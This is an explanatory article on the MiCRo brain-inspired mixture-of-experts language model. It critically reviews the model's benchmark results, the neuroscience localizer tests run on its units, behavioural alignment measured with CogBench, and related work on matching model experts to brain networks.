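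With Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, giving each expert its own attention reduced MiCRo's accuracy. The MoE version, which shares attention across experts and needs fewer resources, beats the MoB version on seven of the eight benchmarks, including the easy ARC questions, where it scores 65.0%. It roughly matches the dense baseline overall.

"Outperforms or matches" therefore fairly describes how the Llama versions compare with the MoB baseline. It is too generous for the dense 3B model, which does better with about a quarter as many parameters in its blocks. In the appendix, AlKhamissi and colleagues say more cautiously that MiCRo "remains comparable" to both baselines on most tasks.

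### After other kinds of training

MiCRo compares better with the dense baseline after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. AlKhamissi and colleagues added a round of DPO to the two models with about a billion parameters and tested them on the same four reasoning benchmarks. The Llama version of MiCRo averaged 26.8%, against 25.4% for its dense baseline, and the OLMo version averaged 31.0%, against 30.1% for its baseline.

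Before DPO, the Llama version was slightly behind the dense baseline. Its average rose by 1.7 points after DPO, while the baseline's stayed the same. The researchers didn't report DPO results for the 3B version, where MiCRo was further behind, or for the MoB baseline, so it is unclear whether the assigned domains caused the improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the general instruction data in Stage 3 with medical data and tested the models on four sets of medical questions. MiCRo again averaged slightly higher than the dense baselines, with 42.2% against 41.9% for the Llama versions and 45.1% against 44.8% for the OLMo versions. Both versions of MiCRo beat their baselines on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, but did worse on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. On the medical part of MMLU, the Llama version of MiCRo scored 28.3% and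 its baseline 26.0%, both close to chance.

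## Whether the model resembles the brain and human behaviour

A model can be "brain-like" in at least four ways. Its design can follow brain networks. Its parts can respond to the tests that neuroscientists use to find those networks. It can make the same choices as people in psychology experiments, which is behavioural alignment. Its internal activity can predict recordings of people's brains, which is neural alignment. A model can be brain-like in one of these ways without the others. For example, a model with no experts might predict brain activity well.

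MiCRo's design follows brain networks. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the neuroscientists' tests on the two Llama versions and report behavioural alignment for four versions. They have not compared MiCRo with brain recordings.

### How a localizer works

The position of the language network differs from person to person, so neuroscientists find it with a localizer. They scan each person reading sentences and strings of made-up words, then look for the regions that respond more to the sentences. Regions that respond only to the sight of letters react similarly to both, so the comparison excludes them.

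AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to ordinary language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the activity of every unit. A unit here is one of the numbers in the vector that a transformer block puts out. For each unit, they calculated

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

where m₁ and v₁ are the mean and variance of its activity over the n₁ sentences, and m₂, v₂ and n₂ are the same for the non-words. A high t means that the unit responds reliably more to sentences. The researchers treated the 1% of units with the highest t as the model's language network.

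Switching off the language units badly damaged the language abilities of all ten models tested. Without its language units, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool" when given "The quick brown fox". It still produced its usual continuation, "jumps over the lazy dog", after losing the same number of random units.

The researchers also adapted localizers for two other networks. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with easy sums using numbers up to 20. For the theory of mind network, they compared stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a false picture of the world, but only the first requires thinking about a mind. These localizers worked less well, as switching off the selected units had the expected effect in three of ten models for multiple demand and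 four of ten for theory of mind.

### What the localizers found in MiCRo

In MiCRo, each expert has its own units in every layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked all the model's units together by selectivity, took the top 10%, and calculated the share of each expert's units in each layer that fell in this group. If selectivity were unrelated to the experts, every share would be about 10%. If the top group included 25% of the Logic expert's units in a layer but only 5% of the units of each other expert, the localizer would have singled out the Logic expert in that layer.

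The multiple demand localizer picked out the Logic expert in both Llama versions. The language localizer picked out the Language expert in early layers but the World expert in later ones. The theory of mind localizer picked out the Social expert only weakly, though more strongly in the larger model. The researchers did not run a localizer for the default mode network, which the World expert is modelled on.

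The multiple demand result is the clearest of these, but it may partly repeat what the routing already showed. Hard and easy sums are both mostly numbers, which the routers tend to send to Logic. The researchers' description of the test doesn't make clear whether they counted a unit as inactive whenever the router chose another expert. If they did, the other three experts would have had little activity to compare, and most of the selective units would have had to be in Logic. If they instead ran every expert on every token, as the demo code can, the result is better evidence that the Logic expert itself responds to difficulty.

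The language result fits the brain analogy less well, since comparing responses to sentences and non-words in people identifies the language network. Sentences differ from non-words in meaning as well as grammar, so in later layers the World expert may be responding to information about the world in the sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak theory of mind result. A model may need to be good at theory of mind before a localizer can find the units responsible. The localizer also has only 10 pairs of stories, compared with 240 pairs of stimuli for language and 100 for multiple demand. If responses vary equally, the estimated difference between two conditions is almost five times as uncertain with 10 stimuli per condition as with 240. Ten pairs are enough to find the network in people but may be too few to rank many thousands of units in a model.

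### Do the selected units matter?

A localizer finds units that respond to a task, but the model may not need those units to do the task. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Schrimpf co-supervised the work. The researchers switched off the 1% of units with the highest t-values and compared the damage with that from switching off random units or the 1% with the lowest t-values.

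Removing the high-scoring units didn't reduce accuracy significantly more than removing other units on three theory of mind benchmarks and three benchmarks of mathematical and visual reasoning. On MATH, removing the lowest-scoring units did significantly more harm than removing the high-scoring ones. Units from the multiple demand localizer mattered more for all three theory of mind benchmarks than units from the theory of mind localizer.

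The result for the lowest-scoring units has a plausible explanation. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but units with a very low t respond more to the control condition. Here that condition was easy arithmetic, so the units could well be useful for mathematics. It is harder to explain why the high-scoring units mattered no more than random ones.

AlKhamissi and colleagues cite this study in the MiCRo paper when they discuss the small number of theory of mind stories. But the multiple demand localizer also failed, even though it had 100 stimuli per condition. The study therefore weakens MiCRo's best localizer result too. The drop in accuracy when the researchers remove the Logic expert is better evidence that it matters for mathematics.

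### Did the model find the experts "on its own"?

AlKhamissi told EPFL that the team had used the neuroscientists' arithmetic test, or localizer, and that "the model was able to identify those experts on its own". This is true only in the narrow sense that the researchers did not specify which expert the hard sums should activate, and did not use the comparison of hard with easy sums as a training target. They had already trained the Logic expert on mathematics, using labels for each phrase. The test checked whether that training had worked, and it would have been surprising if arithmetic had activated the Social expert most.

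A later model from the same laboratory is a better example of networks that form without labels. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, arranged the units of a pretrained model on a two-dimensional sheet and trained neighbouring units to respond alike, without brain data or category labels. Using localizers, they then found separate clusters for language, multiple demand and theory of mind. Selectivity was again weakest for theory of mind, at 0.15, compared with 0.54 for multiple demand and 1.39 for language. The spatial arrangement made the model look more like a brain, but the model predicted activity in people's visual regions about as well without it.

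### Choices in psychology experiments

To compare MiCRo's behaviour with that of people, the researchers used a benchmark that Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, built from seven psychology experiments. It has ten measures of how a participant makes decisions:

| Experiment | What the participant does | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which urn a ball came from | Weight given to prior odds; weight given to new evidence |
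| Horizon task | Chooses repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards | Exploring to learn more; exploring at random |
| Restless bandit | Does the same while the better option keeps changing, and rates its own confidence | Meta-cognition (judging one's own decisions) |
| Instrumental learning | Learns which symbol in a pair pays better | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good news) |
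| Two-step task | Makes two choices in a row to find treasure | Planning ahead from knowledge of how the task works |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between money now and more money later | Preference for immediate gains |
| Balloon task | Pumps up a balloon to earn more, but loses everything if it pops | Risk-taking |

These measures can reveal differences that performance scores miss. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B and its chat version did equally well on the balloon task but took opposite approaches to risk.

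CogBench scales each measure so that 0 is a random participant and 1 is the average person. AlKhamissi and colleagues combined the ten scores into one similarity score:

similarity = 1 − the mean of |s − 1| / max(1, s)

where s is the score on one measure. Suppose a model scores 1.5 on risk-taking and 0.4 on meta-cognition. The errors are 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 and 0.6/1 = 0.60. Their mean is 0.47, so the similarity over these two measures is 0.53.

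Dividing by s stops a very high score from dominating the average, but it also makes the error smaller for scores above the human average than for scores equally far below it. A model that scores 2 has an error of 0.5, while one that scores 0 has an error of 1. The researchers state that the error always lies between 0 and 1, which is true only if s is not negative. A worse-than-random score of −0.5 gives an error of 1.5 unless the researchers clip it. The formula also compares models only with the average person. Individuals differ from that average, so it would help to know what similarity a typical person would get.

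The Llama-3.2-1B version of MiCRo was more similar to people than both the dense baseline and the MoB baseline. The 3B version was also ahead on average, while the two much smaller SmolLM2 versions were about level with their baselines. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that alignment is stronger in larger models. However, both larger models are Llama and both smaller ones are SmolLM2, so the difference could come from the model family. They don't show results for the OLMo version, which has about a billion parameters and could have helped separate the effect of size from that of family.

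The lead over the MoB baseline suggests that the assigned domains made the Llama versions behave more like people, though it is unclear why. All seven experiments concern learning and decision-making, and none tests understanding of what another person thinks or feels. There is no obvious reason why a separate Social expert should make a model's attitude to risk more human. The researchers could investigate by repeating CogBench with each expert removed and seeing which of the ten measures change.

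### Do the experts match the right networks?

Even if MiCRo's experts are specialized, they may not divide the work as the brain does. The World expert is the most doubtful case because so much of its training material was general knowledge. Its 200 world-building examples have some connection with imagination, which engages the default mode network, but general-knowledge questions, such as those about chemistry, have little to do with the daydreaming associated with that network.

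Physical common sense, spatial reasoning, and cause and effect make up 400 of the World expert's 1,000 examples. Some of this material may instead belong to the brain's network for intuitive physics. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest modelling a fifth expert on that network.

The boundary between the World and Social experts is also less clear in the brain than in the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues describe both the default mode and theory of mind networks as including the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain near the midline. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched five brain networks to cognitive domains for one of their datasets, and paired the default mode network with social cognition. They had no domain for world knowledge as such, and they paired the nearest one, abstract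 meaning, with the language network.

Some evidence still supports keeping the two experts apart. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by DiNicola, Braga and Buckner, *Parallel distributed networks dissociate episodic and social functions within the individual*. As its title indicates, it separates networks for remembering events from networks for social thought within a single person's brain. But this distinction supports an expert for memory and imagined events more than one for general knowledge.

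The Logic expert is easier to defend because the multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult problem, but the expert may still be broad. Sourati and colleagues used a database of published brain-imaging studies to map one region most associated with calculation and another most associated with reasoning and cognitive control. The two regions were the same size and shared less than a quarter of their volume.

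### Predicting brain activity

Researchers usually test neural alignment with an encoding model. People read or listen to text in a scanner, and a language model processes the same text. The researchers then fit a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the language model's vectors, and test it on text they didn't use for fitting. A higher correlation between predicted and actual activity means better alignment.

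If MiCRo's experts resemble the brain networks they are modelled on, each expert's vectors should predict activity in its own network better than the other experts' vectors do. AlKhamissi and colleagues left testing this for future work because they lacked suitable data. They write that the tasks in existing recordings rarely engage the multiple demand network, and that many experiments present similar items in blocks, which makes it hard to isolate the response to each one.

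This doesn't explain why the MiCRo researchers left out the Language expert. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues had already used two sets of recordings from the human language network and found that small groups of language-selective units predicted its activity better than equally small random groups. One set covers 1,000 sentences, and the MiCRo researchers used 1,000 sentences from the same study to compare routing with human ratings.

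Sourati and colleagues ran a broader test of the idea on other models, and don't cite MiCRo. They took three ordinary models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and made experts from each in six domains (sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract). They made one set by fine-tuning on text from each domain, and another by telling the model in a prompt that it was an expert in that domain. They then used recordings from 62 people in three datasets to rank the experts by how well each predicted activity inside a brain region compared with outside it.

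Matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly so in 12. If specialization made no difference, the matching expert's average rank would be 3.5 out of six. The best average rank was 1.94, for a prompted Llama model and recordings of three people listening to stories.

"All 18" overstates how consistent the effect was, because the researchers reported each combination at its best setting, such as the layer that gave the strongest result. When they shuffled the experts' labels and chose the best settings in the same way, the experts still beat chance by an average of 0.31 ranks, compared with 0.55 for the correctly labelled experts. This difference is statistically significant, but much of the apparent advantage came from choosing the settings. Without that selection, 66 of 90 results were above chance.

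The controls are stronger evidence that the content of the specialization mattered. Sourati and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text in altered styles, including pirate English. This had nearly four times as large an effect on how the models predicted brain activity as cognitive specialization did, but the changes didn't line up with particular brain regions in the same way.

These results make it more plausible that MiCRo's experts would match their brain networks, since the researchers also trained them on text from different domains. They don't show that a model needs separate modules to match brain networks, because a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning. MiCRo's other results can't replace a test against brain data, because among the six experts made from one model, those with the most specialized behaviour didn't reliably match their brain regions best.

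All three datasets are public, so researchers could run the same test on MiCRo by comparing the four experts' vectors within each network. They could then repeat the comparison with the MoB baseline to see whether the result depends on the assigned domains.
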